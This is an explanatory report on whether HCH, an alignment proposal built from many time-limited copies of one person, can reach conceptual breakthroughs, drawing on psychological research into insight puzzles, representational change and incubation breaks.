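# Insight, Incubation and the Time Limits on Deliberators in HCH

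## HCH, short deliberations and the argument from insight

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is a proposed definition of what a person would conclude about a question after thinking it through well. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want), published it in January 2016. It imagines a very large number of copies of one person. Each copy receives one question, thinks about it for a limited time, may ask other copies further questions, then writes down an answer and stops. The time limit leads critics to doubt that HCH could produce a conceptual breakthrough, because breakthroughs seem to require one person to think about a problem over months or years.

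### How copies divide a question

Christiano's definition, which the alignment researcher Adam Shimi reproduces in *Epistemology of HCH*, begins with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives the answer that Hugh himself would give if he had the machine to help him. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult the machine too, and so can the Hugh imitated in answering him, and so on. This chain of consultations ends, and the first Hugh gets his answer, as long as each Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks only questions smaller than the one he received. If each Hugh passed his question on unchanged, the chain would never end.

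*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on dividing up thought, illustrates the mechanism with a multiplication. A person is asked "What is 351 × 5019?" and may ask sub-questions. She could ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, then add the last 5019 herself: 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669. The copy who works on 300 × 5019 sees only that product and doesn't know what it is for. In this report, a deliberator is a copy working on one question, and an episode is the time it has for that question.

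Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking in general can be divided like this, into small tasks for people who each see only a part. Arithmetic is easy to divide because everyone knows beforehand how to split it up. But a deliberator who faces a mathematical conjecture has to think "I could prove this if I had lemmas A, B and C" before sending anything to other copies, and finding the right lemmas can be the hard part.

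### Considered judgment

Christiano had worked out the idea earlier under another name. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines being given a question Q and spending a few days on it. He can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. He also has an oracle that immediately answers any question Q′ with his considered judgment about Q′. That judgment is what he would have written down if he had spent the same few days on Q′ with the same oracle.

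Christiano makes this exact by treating questions and answers as computer files of at most one gigabyte each. The oracle is a function J that takes a question file and returns an answer file. R(Q, J) is the answer Christiano writes after spending a few days on Q, during which he may call J as often as he likes, and R[J] is the function that gives this answer for every Q. Since he can always give J's answer, R[J] should be at least as good as J. If J = R[J], further reflection doesn't change his views, and J is his considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J may be random. There can be several, and some may be bad. Christiano gives the example of a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer to every other question.

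Each deliberation lasts a few days rather than a lifetime because it has to be short enough for a real person to repeat. Anyone who has J can find out R(Q, J) by giving the person the question and waiting, but no one can observe what a person would conclude after a thousand years. Christiano wanted to train a predictor on cases that can be observed. The machine would predict his answer 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case he would go through the procedure himself.

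He offered HCH as a specification of a person's "enlightened judgment" because of this same concreteness. He thought it had plenty of problems but knew of nothing better that was equally precise. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, time to weigh every option and a clear view of their own biases. That definition sets a goal without giving a method for reaching it, whereas HCH is a procedure that an engineer could try to approximate.

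### Chains and trees

Ought separates two ways of getting long work out of short episodes. Let H be a worker with 15 minutes, and let f(x, n) be a method for solving task x with at most n calls to such workers. Under iteration, the workers follow one another:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. A worker receives the task, an empty starting note and the information that two calls remain. The next receives the task and the first worker's partial answer, and the last receives the task and the second's. Together they have worked 45 minutes on one problem, each leaving notes for a successor. Under recursion, a worker asks instead of inheriting:

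f(x, n) = H(x, H with a limit of n calls)

Here each worker can send sub-questions to further workers, who can do the same until the shared allowance runs out. HCH is the case where n is unbounded.

A chain of deliberators is a special case of the HCH tree, because a deliberator can write its notes into a question, add "carry on from here" and send it all to a copy. Christiano relies on this for long computations, in which each copy does one step and asks for the result of the rest. A defender of HCH can therefore use relays as well as sub-questions, so evidence about how well people take over each other's half-finished thinking bears directly on HCH.

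In a chain, anything a worker thinks of but doesn't write down is lost. Ought found the same loss inside the tree when it considered real workers. In the ideal case a sub-question returns its answer immediately, but real helpers take time. Pausing the asker's time limit during the wait would give that person extra time to think, which breaks the constraint the design is meant to respect. Ought preferred to have one worker act up to the first sub-question, a different worker up to the next, and so on, although this discards any internal state a worker had built up. Ought judged the loss probably acceptable so long as workers could add notes to the shared workspace, and this judgment is close to the centre of the dispute about insight.

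### How long, and how much to read

The definition does not fix the length of an episode. Christiano's considered judgment takes "a few days", or two days in one passage. He thought the length mattered because his answers would not be reasonable after a few seconds, while a few days would leave time to ask "How should I approach this question?" and digest the reply. Ought's workers have 15 minutes. When a reader of the 2016 post proposed one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels, Christiano guessed that such a tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader was not persuaded, since a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the scheme, also argues about agents who live for one day.

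Both of them had a point, because they were counting different things. With ten levels and ten questions per deliberator, there are 1,111,111,111 deliberators, who together put in about three million years of thought, though each has only a day.

Message size is also a free parameter. A gigabyte of plain text holds well over a hundred million words, so Christiano's limit on files would hardly ever matter. The tighter limit is how much a deliberator can take in. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 15-minute worker can read fewer than 4,000 words before the episode ends. Ought addresses this with pointers, which let a message refer to a book or a long list that the worker can open in part or pass on unopened. With pointers, a tree of short-lived workers can in principle carry out any computation, however much data it involves, but this doesn't establish whether anyone in the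 tree can come to understand material that takes longer than an episode to absorb.

### "A human thinking for a long time"

In March 2021 several alignment researchers argued about this in the comments under Ajeya Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. John Wentworth had compared getting good work out of a capable AI system to getting a good contract as a business owner who knows no law. Rohin Shah suggested that after a year of study the owner might do as well as an expert, and that iterated amplification, a training scheme meant to approximate HCH, offered hope of a similar gain. Wentworth objected that amplification adds people without giving any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had spoken loosely, and said the hope was that a team of perhaps 2^100 copies of the owner could draft the contract as well as the expert.

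Wentworth then asked where people had got the idea that HCH yields the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time. Cotra answered with the example of choosing a house. One person with plenty of time would visit every neighbourhood in every city and compare them on safety, price and other features. Many clones could instead each assess one feature of one neighbourhood and pass summaries up to a clone who compares them. Wentworth replied that the idea therefore assumes that problems factor, and Cotra agreed. Raymond Arnold had understood the hope to be that many people thinking briefly would divide the work well enough to match one person thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed that he had this in mind if all went well, and said that nobody knew whether it would. Shimi traced the idea back to the few days of considered judgment.

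In a neighbouring thread, Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and said that "nobody in HCH thinks for a long time", though the total thinking time may be long. Cotra said she knew that and used the long-thinking human as shorthand for the role HCH plays in a larger plan. Shah similarly held that safety requires only that a large team of non-expert copies be as capable as an expert, and that the long thinker is an intuition pump for why that might be so.

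By the end of the exchange, nobody defended a structural equivalence between HCH and one person who thinks for years. The remaining hope was that HCH could reach similar results, but how plausible that is depends heavily on the example. House-buying is a favourable one when the features of a neighbourhood are known in advance, each can be checked separately, and a summary loses little. But a buyer might realise after months of looking that the search was for the wrong kind of life, which would not be on any clone's list of things to check.

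### The argument in five premises

"Thinking for a long time" runs together four quantities that HCH pulls apart.

| | Total time | Time per person | Continuity | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher on one problem for ten years | Up to ten years | Up to ten years | Broken by nights, holidays and other work | One |
| A chain of *n* workers under iteration | *n* × 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Work can run on without a pause; each worker comes once | *n* |
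| HCH with ten levels, ten questions each and one-day episodes | About three million years | One day | One stretch each, with no return after a break of weeks | About 1.1 billion |

The deliberators in HCH all start with the same memories and habits, unlike the members of any human team. Anything one of them learns after that reaches the others only through messages.

The argument from insight uses two terms. A representation is how a solver encodes a problem: the objects it contains, the moves the solver allows and what counts as the goal. Immersion is one person's long engagement with one problem, including breaks.

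1. Some of the questions that people would put to HCH need a new representation.
2. People reach such representations only through long immersion.
3. What immersion builds up in a person cannot be handed over to another in messages or notes.
4. No deliberator in HCH is immersed for long.
5. Nothing else in HCH can take the place of immersion.

It follows that HCH will fail on some questions that the same person could have answered given years, and to that extent it is an inaccurate account of the person's enlightened judgment. A defender of HCH needs to refute only one step of this argument.

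Christiano and Wentworth both accept the need for new representations. Christiano lists finding the physical theory that best explains our observations among the things considered judgment should manage, and he expected an answer as good as contemporary physics. In *The Plan*, Wentworth says that his field, the theory of agency and alignment, lacks the right frames, and that researchers do not know which questions matter, which approximations hold or how to break the problem into subproblems. The last of these is a particular problem for HCH, because a deliberator can get help only by breaking a problem into subproblems.

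The claim that people reach such insights only through long immersion is empirical, and it leaves open why immersion works. If it works by providing many hours of thought, HCH has more hours than any scientist. If it works because the solver sets the problem aside for a month and then returns to it, a one-day deliberator can't do that, however many colleagues it has. If it works because one person remembers thousands of details and can connect them, neither more hours nor breaks will help unless one deliberator has all those details in memory.

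Contrary to the critics' view of handovers, Ought's design relies on the written workspace to put successive workers into roughly comparable states of mind. This should be easier for copies of one person than for strangers, because copies share a vocabulary and can guess what their own cryptic notes mean. It is less clear how much of a scientist's grasp of a problem can be written down at all, and copies have no advantage in conveying what the person cannot put into words.

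The claim that no deliberator is immersed for long is true by definition for the original HCH with short episodes. It may not hold for strong HCH, a later variant in which a deliberator can send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted. If the copies are computations whose state a machine can save, such a copy could resume where it had stopped and accumulate days of deliberation. Ought's version for human workers rules this out because no one can store a person's state of mind and restart it; a different worker reads the old workspace instead. A reader of *The Plan* who was otherwise hopeful about HCH conceded that long reflection was among the tasks least suited to it unless each person had much more than a day, since the people doing it would have to change along the way.

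Proponents of HCH argue mostly against the last premise. A deliberator with an oracle can ask which methods suit a question, which lines of reasoning it has overlooked and where a proposed method goes wrong. In Christiano's account, it can also go through every possible theory, so it only has to recognise which of two theories is better and never has to come up with one.

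## Insight as a change in how a problem is represented

The argument from insight assumes that some questions need a new representation. Psychologists have studied changes of representation for about a century, mostly by giving people small puzzles and recording where they get stuck. They broadly agree that people often get stuck because they have represented the puzzle badly, but they still dispute whether getting unstuck takes a special mental process.

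### Search and restructuring

The Gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany in the 1910s, held that a solution appears when the parts of a problem reorganise in the solver's mind into a better-balanced whole. Scheerer (1963) described this in the *Scientific American* article *Problem-Solving* as a sudden shift in how a person views the problem.

A well-known example is the nine-dot problem, in which the solver has to draw four straight lines through a three-by-three square of dots without lifting the pencil. Most people keep their lines inside the square, although no rule requires it, and four such lines reach eight dots at most. The solution has three corners, two of them outside the square. It starts at the top-left dot, runs down the left column and continues past the last dot, then turns back up diagonally through two dots to a point beyond the right end of the top row. From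 there it returns along that row to the first dot and finishes along the diagonal to the bottom right.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory of problem solving makes it possible to say exactly what changes here. A problem, as the solver represents it, has a starting state s, a set O of permitted moves and a set G of goal states. Search means looking for moves from O that lead from s into G:

oₙ( … o₂(o₁(s)) … ) ∈ G

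Restructuring replaces s, O or G, and insight is solving a problem through such a replacement. In the nine-dot problem, most people start with a set of moves O that contains only lines ending on a dot, and searching with those moves never finds a solution. Once O includes lines that end on blank paper, the problem can be solved in four moves.

Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, call a puzzle a move problem if the solver is given the starting state s, the operators O and the goal states G. They doubt that a strict definition of an insight problem would be useful, so they list eight features that such problems tend to share. Typically, the wording allows several representations, but the most likely ones contain no solution, so the solver has to find another. Breaks and well-chosen hints may help. A good representation leads quickly to the answer, using knowledge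 the solver already has, and the answer brings a feeling of "aha!" whether people find it themselves or hear it from someone else.

Restructuring is not always necessary. In one puzzle Batchelder gave his students, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at 50 miles an hour each, while a fly shuttles between them at 100 miles an hour until they collide. A solver can find how far the fly travels by adding up its ever shorter legs (66⅔ miles, then 22²⁄₉, and so on), which total 100 miles. Or the solver can notice that the trains meet after an hour, in which time the fly covers 100 miles. Here restructuring only saves effort. HCH can put plenty of effort into a problem, so the argument against it needs problems like the nine dots, where more effort under the old representation doesn't produce a solution.

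### How an impasse breaks

The most detailed account of restructuring is representational change theory, which Stellan Ohlsson developed from the 1980s onwards. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) derives predictions about particular puzzles from the theory.

On this account, a new problem reminds people of old ones. Familiar concepts, methods and rules come to mind automatically and fix the range of approaches a person will consider. If past experience fits the problem badly, none of those approaches works. The person runs out of moves to try and stops, which is called an impasse. A change in how the problem is represented then activates other knowledge that was in memory but dormant. If this makes a short solution available, the person carries it out quickly after the long hesitation.

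Knoblich and colleagues describe two ways the representation can change. One is constraint relaxation, in which the solver drops a rule that was never part of the problem. For example, people normally open doors without damaging them, so someone facing a locked door looks for a key. In an emergency it may be better to drop that rule and look for an axe. Narrow rules should be easier to drop than broad ones, because dropping a broad rule forces the solver to revise more of the representation.

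In chunk decomposition, the solver takes a familiar pattern apart. Practice teaches people to see recurring groups of features as units, or chunks, which they then recognise automatically. The numeral VII is a loose chunk, because its parts V, I and I are also numerals. X is a tight chunk, because neither of its slanting strokes means anything alone, and tight chunks should be harder to break up.

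Knoblich and colleagues regard both of these as the mind's responses to repeated failure, and don't claim that people can do either at will. A deliberator in HCH can ask a copy to look at a problem differently, but if this account is right, the copy would have to fail for a while or receive a hint before it could do so.

### Matchstick arithmetic

Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make the equation true by moving a single stick. Every solution takes one move, so any difference in difficulty comes from how hard that move is to think of.

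People bring three rules from school arithmetic to these puzzles: a number can't change by itself, a plus sign can't turn into something else, and an equation states a calculation, so one that only equates a thing with itself is useless. Nobody who keeps to all three rules can solve the puzzles. The rule about numbers is the narrowest, since it concerns single numerals, and the rule about calculations is the broadest, since it concerns the form of the whole equation.

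In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg worked on one set of problems and then a second set of the same types, with five minutes for each problem. The table shows an example of each type and the median times, with unsolved problems counted as 300 seconds.

| Example | Solution | What the solver has to give up | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Fixed numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
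| I = II + II | I = III − II | Fixed numbers and fixed signs | 155 s | 38 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Fixed numbers, and seeing X and V as wholes | 140 s | 42 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Fixed signs, and equations as calculations | 300 s | 10 s |

To turn XI into VI, the solver slides one stroke of the X until the two strokes form a V. Three-quarters of the students did this within the limit. To solve III = III + III, the solver turns the upright stick of the plus sign so that the sign becomes a second equals sign. The median of 300 seconds means that more than half the students failed, even though a schoolchild would know everything in the equation.

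A further experiment separated the two obstacles. Knoblich and colleagues gave some students double equations such as VI = III = III, whose solution is VI = III + III. Because the unusual double form is given at the start, nobody has to think of it. All 16 students who began with double equations solved the one that required changing a sign, while only 61% of the 18 who began with ordinary equations solved the ordinary version. Students who had seen double equations then solved the ordinary version in a median of 11 seconds, against 175 seconds for students who hadn't. For problems that required breaking up an X or a V, the form of the equation made little difference at first, with 61% solving the ordinary version and 69% the double one. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in specific features of the representation rather than in a general shortage of thinking power.

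The improvement between sets also suggests that one person can pass an insight to another. When time ran out, the experimenters told the student the solution. In an experiment with 78 students in Chicago, more than half failed their first problem of the III = III + III type and so heard the answer. On the next problem of that type, three-quarters of all the students took 18 seconds or less, so many of them were quickly using a representation they had not discovered themselves. For these puzzles, a single worked example was enough, even when the next equation had different numerals in a different order.

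The experiments also count against the idea that solvers keep repeating the same wrong approach until a break lets them forget it. Participants often got out of their impasses without a break, while looking at an unchanging screen. Evidently, a puzzle of this size doesn't require one.

### The mutilated checkerboard

In a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946, the right representation makes an even greater difference. Someone cuts two diagonally opposite corner squares off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the rest?

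Most people start by laying dominoes, on a real board or in their heads. Each arrangement fails, but that doesn't show that the next one will, and there are a great many arrangements. Even the uncut board has 12,988,816 complete coverings. Thinking about the colours of the squares solves the problem. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, wherever it lies, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The covering is therefore impossible.

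Once found, the new representation fits in one sentence: every domino covers one black square and one white. Anyone who knows what a chessboard looks like can check the rest in a few seconds. That sentence may replace an enormous search. The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a test for programs that prove theorems. With resolution, a standard method, the proof in McCarthy's formulation grows exponentially with the size of the board, though short proofs exist if the program may introduce additional variables. On large boards, extra time is therefore a poor substitute for a good representation, even for HCH.

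In their 1990 paper *In Search of Insight*, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people come to think of the colours. They gave each participant one of four boards: a blank grid, an ordinary coloured board, a grid with the words "black" and "pink" in alternate squares, or a grid with "bread" and "butter" instead. The "bread" and "butter" grid was the easiest. People who received it needed about one hint on average, compared with about three for the blank grid, and solved the puzzle in roughly half the time. The ordinary colours helped less than "bread" and "butter", probably because people expect a chessboard to be coloured and so ignore the colours. One graduate student in chemical engineering worked for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without finding the answer.

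Kaplan and Simon still explained these results in terms of search. They proposed that a person who keeps failing to cover the board with dominoes starts to search for a different representation of the problem, and that some rules of thumb narrow this search. A useful one is to look for whatever stays the same across failures. A solver who places 30 dominoes always has two squares of the same colour left over, and noticing this brings the solver close to the proof.

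The mathematician Shmuel Winograd gave a proof that uses the directions of the dominoes instead of colour. The top row of the cut board has seven squares. Dominoes lying along it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of upright dominoes must extend into the second row. The same reasoning applies down the board, so an odd number of upright dominoes cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, and their total is odd. The same argument for columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board's 62 squares takes 31. A searcher who misses the colouring proof could still find this one, so a large group whose members try different approaches has more than one proof to find, though copies of one person may all try the same approaches.

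### Does insight need a special process?

James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed in 2001 that people solve insight problems with two ordinary habits. They choose whichever move seems to bring them closest to the goal, and they check whether they are making enough progress to reach it in the moves they have left. They look for a different kind of move only when progress falls short. The theory is called progress monitoring, after the second habit.

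The nine-dot problem shows why this could keep people stuck. Covering nine dots with four lines requires an average of 2.25 new dots per line. A line along the top row covers three dots, leaving six for three lines. A line down the right-hand column adds two, leaving four for two lines, and a line back along the bottom adds two more. Each of these lines covers at least the average needed at that point. Only the last line, up the left-hand column, falls short, covering one dot and missing the centre. People stay inside the square because the failure becomes visible so late, and a solver who can look several moves ahead should abandon the square sooner. *What makes an insight problem?* reports a classification of the nine-dot problem as a "hybrid" rather than a pure insight problem, which fits the suspicion that much of its difficulty lies in planning.

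Robert Weisberg goes further and regards creative thinking as business as usual, with no separate faculty of insight. On this view, people adapt what they know to a new case, learn from what goes wrong, and adapt it again. One of his arguments comes from experiments with Joseph Alba in 1981. If the nine-dot problem were difficult only because people assume they must stay inside the square, then telling them they may leave it should be enough. Weisberg and Alba found that this clue did not ensure a solution. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a puzzle may require other work besides the insight. That is plausible for nine dots, since a person who knows that lines may leave the square still has to find which lines. It also means that a short message won't always convey an insight as completely as it did with the matchsticks.

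*AHA!* (Kaplan, 1988) uses a computer model to show how ordinary processes could produce sudden restructuring. The model simulates a puzzle by the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker, in which people must fix a candle to a wall so that it can burn normally, using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. In Duncker's experiment, everyone solved the puzzle when the tacks lay outside the box, but only 43% did when the tacks were in it, apparently because people then saw the box only as a container.

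Kaplan's program is a network of linked units, which stand for objects, the roles objects can play, actions, and complete ideas such as "attach the box with tacks". Activity spreads through the links until the network settles, and the most active idea becomes the next proposal. If the idea fails, Kaplan suppresses it and the network settles again. The program has no component for insight. When the box and the tacks were represented separately, it reached a workable idea on its fourth proposal. When a single unit for "box of tacks" was favoured instead, it took ten proposals. When Kaplan strengthened that unit further, the program got stuck after 11 proposals. In experiments by Sam Glucksberg and Weisberg, the proportion of people who solved comparable versions of the puzzle fell in the same order, from 100% to 85% and 77%.

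These results show that restructuring doesn't require a special mechanism, at least in a small puzzle, but they don't explain how a person forms a representation that nobody has provided. Kaplan put both ways of seeing the box into the network beforehand, along with every physically possible combination of object, instrument and action. The program could switch between these but couldn't add to them.

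More recent experiments suggest that search and restructuring work together. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports a test with 168 people on a puzzle in which 16 matches form five squares. The solver must move three matches to leave four squares of the same size. Four separate squares use up all 16 matches, so no two squares in the solution can share a side. Solvers need this idea, but they also have to search for the right matches to move. Separate hints had little effect, and the experimenters concluded that the solution depends on combining search with representational change.

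The best recent support for Ohlsson's side is *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), in which Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players the mutilated checkerboard problem. The players solved it more often than other people did but had a weaker feeling of "aha!". Chess players think about the colours of squares all the time, so they have the crucial knowledge close at hand and don't need to change their representation as much. If the "aha!" were only pleasure at solving a hard puzzle, there would be less reason to expect it to depend on how much the representation had to change. But a follower of Weisberg can also accept the result, since it equally illustrates how much solutions depend on past experience.

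### Feelings of warmth

If insight arrives suddenly, people should not feel it coming. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this by having people mark how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds, on a three-centimetre line that ran from cold to hot. In one of the insight puzzles, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to find the day on which they cover half of it. The answer is day 59, but people who start by dividing 60 by two get stuck on day 30.

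In the first experiment, 19 people gave usable ratings on insight puzzles and on multi-step problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs one at a time. The second experiment, with usable ratings from 39 people, compared insight puzzles with school algebra. Warmth ratings rose gradually in the minute before people solved an algebra problem, but hardly rose before they solved an insight puzzle, and then jumped.

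Metcalfe and Wiebe measured the difference with a statistic called gamma, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive here if warmth rose more steeply on ordinary problems than on insight puzzles. When they measured the rise per unit of time, gamma averaged 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A gamma of 0.26 means that, when an ordinary problem is compared with an insight puzzle the same person solved, warmth rose more steeply on the ordinary problem about 63 times in 100. The difference is real but modest, and many insight puzzles must have felt warmer as people went along. The choice of puzzles may also have favoured the result, because Metcalfe and Wiebe allowed themselves to leave out any that earlier participants had said were solved by grinding out the solution.

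Participants also ranked the puzzles beforehand by how likely they were to solve them. For algebra, the rankings predicted success moderately well, with a gamma of 0.40. For insight puzzles the gamma was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from chance. People expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles and solved 34%. How often other participants solved a puzzle predicted success far better, with a gamma of 0.77.

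A deliberator in HCH who has to decide which lines of work deserve more copies could ask each copy how close it is to an answer, but on problems that need an insight, the copies may not know. The deliberator would learn more by sending the same question to many copies and counting how many succeed, provided the copies do not all make the same attempt.

Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight problem by the pattern of a person's warmth ratings. If the ratings stay flat and then jump, the problem was an insight problem for that person. This definition has the advantage of applying to people as well as puzzles, but a later experiment weakens it. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to work out how 32 magic tricks were done and reported whether each solution had come to them by insight. Warmth did not differ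 between solutions with insight and solutions without it. The flat pattern may therefore depend more on the puzzle than on how a person solves it.

Even a perfectly flat rating would not prove that nothing was happening. Kaplan's network changes gradually inside while its proposals change abruptly, and a person could likewise approach a solution without feeling it. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks cite Metcalfe and Wiebe's results as evidence of processes that people cannot report. Such processes would also affect what thinking aloud can capture. Because a sudden feeling is compatible with both main views of how insight works, insight is better defined by restructuring.

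### From puzzles to new concepts

Laboratory experiments support the first premise of the argument in a limited form. People sometimes fail at problems well within their abilities because they have represented them badly, and a new representation can let them succeed. This is true even if Weisberg is right that they find the new representation by ordinary thinking, since the argument against HCH does not require insight to be a special faculty.

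The same experiments don't support the claim that new representations need long immersion. Knoblich and colleagues stopped their participants after five minutes, and many had restructured the problem by then. One of Ought's 15-minute workers could do the same. But psychologists choose puzzles that people can solve within a session, so their experiments couldn't have found insights that take years.

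A more serious limitation is that the solver must already have the necessary knowledge. Batchelder and Alexander list the use of familiar knowledge as a typical feature of insight problems, and Ohlsson's theory relies on it, because a new representation works by activating dormant knowledge in memory. Someone who solves III = III + III already knows what an equals sign is and that three equals three, and someone who solves the checkerboard already knows about colours and counting. The difficulty is seeing that this knowledge applies. When Wentworth says that the theory of agency lacks the right frames, he means that the necessary ideas may not be in anybody's memory yet, in which case reactivating existing knowledge would not be enough.

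Metcalfe and Wiebe adopted Sternberg and Davidson's suggestion that small puzzles can serve as a model for scientific insight. This was a reasonable start, since psychologists first learned of the sequence of effort, impasse and sudden idea from scientists' reports of their discoveries. But solving a puzzle and making a discovery can follow the same sequence and still require different things. Knoblich and colleagues themselves accept that gradual transformation fits what is known about long creative work, and object only that it can't explain why one single-move puzzle is harder than another. The case for sudden restructuring is therefore strongest for puzzles that take minutes, while the view Weisberg defends draws on detailed studies of artists and scientists.

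This division matters for HCH because gradual transformation is easier to pass from one deliberator to the next. If a new concept grows through many small changes to old ones, each deliberator in a chain might make one change and write it down. If it depends on one large restructuring by somebody with the whole problem in mind, the chain may never produce the concept. Matchstick experiments can't show which of these is right, because the problems they use always require a single step.

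Metcalfe and Wiebe mention a case that shows how much more work a new concept can take than a puzzle. For many years mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's fifth postulate, the parallel postulate, from the other four, and all attempts failed. In Ohlsson's terms, they could relax a constraint by supposing that more than one parallel to a line passes through a given point. That supposition fits in a sentence, but a person who hears it does not yet have a new geometry. Somebody still has to work out what triangles and distances are like without the postulate, and become convinced that the result is consistent. None of the participants in these experiments had to do anything comparable after they moved the stick.

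## Whether setting a problem aside helps

The long immersion described in the argument's second premise includes breaks, which might explain some of its benefit. If they do, their length matters, because a one-day deliberator can't take a month off.

In 1926, the English political scientist Graham Wallas described the role of such breaks by dividing creative thinking into four stages. In preparation, a person works on the problem consciously and tries the obvious approaches. In incubation, the person sets the problem aside and does other things. In illumination, an idea arrives, and in verification, the person tests it and works out the details. *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1989) illustrates the stages with the legend of Archimedes, who could not think how to measure the volume of a crown, gave up, took a bath and noticed the water rise.

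The legend doesn't show whether the break helped, because Archimedes might have found the answer sooner by carrying on, and people don't tell stories about problems that were set aside and never solved. Experimenters therefore use a control group. *Don't Wait to Incubate* (Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual design, in which one group works on a problem, does an unrelated task for a fixed time and then returns to the problem. The control group spends the same total time working on the problem, but without a break. Everyone works alone, and the main difference between the groups is the break.

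### The first experiments

Catharine Patrick ran the first experiment on incubation in 1938. Dodds, Ward and Smith describe it in *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*. Patrick asked people to propose scientific methods for studying how heredity and environment affect human beings. One group talked through the problem aloud and made a proposal straight away. The other group took a diary home, wrote down any ideas they had, and returned with a proposal two to three weeks later. Scientists rated the diary group's proposals higher.

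This task is closer to real research than any matchstick puzzle, and the break is the longest in the experimental literature. But Patrick never told the diary group to stop thinking about the problem, so her result could be due to extra hours of work rather than the break. The group could also have read about the problem or talked to other people. She counted incubation as having occurred when an early idea came back several times and became the main theme of the proposal, which happened for 96% of people, but an idea can recur without the break having improved it.

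Robert Olton tried to keep the problem interesting while controlling the time more closely. He gave a difficult chess problem to players between beginner and expert level, and told half of them to take a two-hour break at some point. Half of each group solved it, and Olton concluded that there was no sign of incubation. However, the players chose when to leave, did as they liked during the break and often came back early.

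The most informative early study is Jeanne Silveira's 1971 dissertation. Her participants had four chains of three links each and had to join them into one closed loop for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3 cents. The obvious method is to open one link on each chain, but that costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to connect the other three chains, which costs 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 15 cents. This is restructuring in the sense of the previous section, because the solver has to come to see that chain as a supply of links rather than a piece of the loop.

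Everyone in the first experiment had 35 minutes to work on the problem, starting once they understood why the obvious method was too expensive. Silveira interrupted some people after 3 minutes and others after 13, and sent them away for 30 minutes or three and a half hours. Of those who took a break, 61% solved the problem, compared with 47% of those who worked straight through. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence against an effect. An experiment would need nearly 200 people in each group to detect a difference of that size four times in five, and only 49 of Silveira's participants took a break.

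People whom Silveira interrupted late were more likely to solve the problem than those she interrupted early. According to Kaplan and Davidson, only the group with a late interruption and a long break did better than the control group. That group was the best of four, so its result alone could have been luck, but Silveira then repeated the combination with new participants. This time 81% of those who took the break solved the problem, against 38% of the control group. Olton later tried to reproduce Silveira's finding and failed.

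### How large the effect is

Of the 39 experiments Dodds and colleagues counted up to the early 2000s, 26 found that a break helped, 3 found that it helped only some groups of people, and 10 found no benefit. Such a count doesn't measure how large each effect was, so later reviewers averaged the effect sizes instead.

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found an average effect of about 0.3. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined 195 effects from 52 studies and found an average of 0.393, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. Both averages are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

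For a puzzle that people either solve or don't, d can be converted into a solution rate. Suppose that how well people do follows a bell curve, that those above some threshold solve the puzzle, and that a break moves the whole curve up by d standard deviations. If a proportion p of the control group succeeds, the proportion after a break is

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When half of the control group solves a puzzle, an effect of 0.3 raises the rate to 62%, and an effect of 0.4 raises it to 66%. When only 10% of the control group solves it, the rates are 16% and 19%. Silveira's first experiment fits this range well, whereas the gap in the second corresponds to a d of more than 1 and is probably an overestimate.

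These gains are useful to a person working alone, but HCH can get similar ones by giving the problem to more deliberators. If one deliberator has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 19% chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. A second copy therefore helps about as much as a break, or less if both copies make the same mistakes. Even then, an advantage of this size from breaks wouldn't show that HCH needs deliberators who can take long ones.

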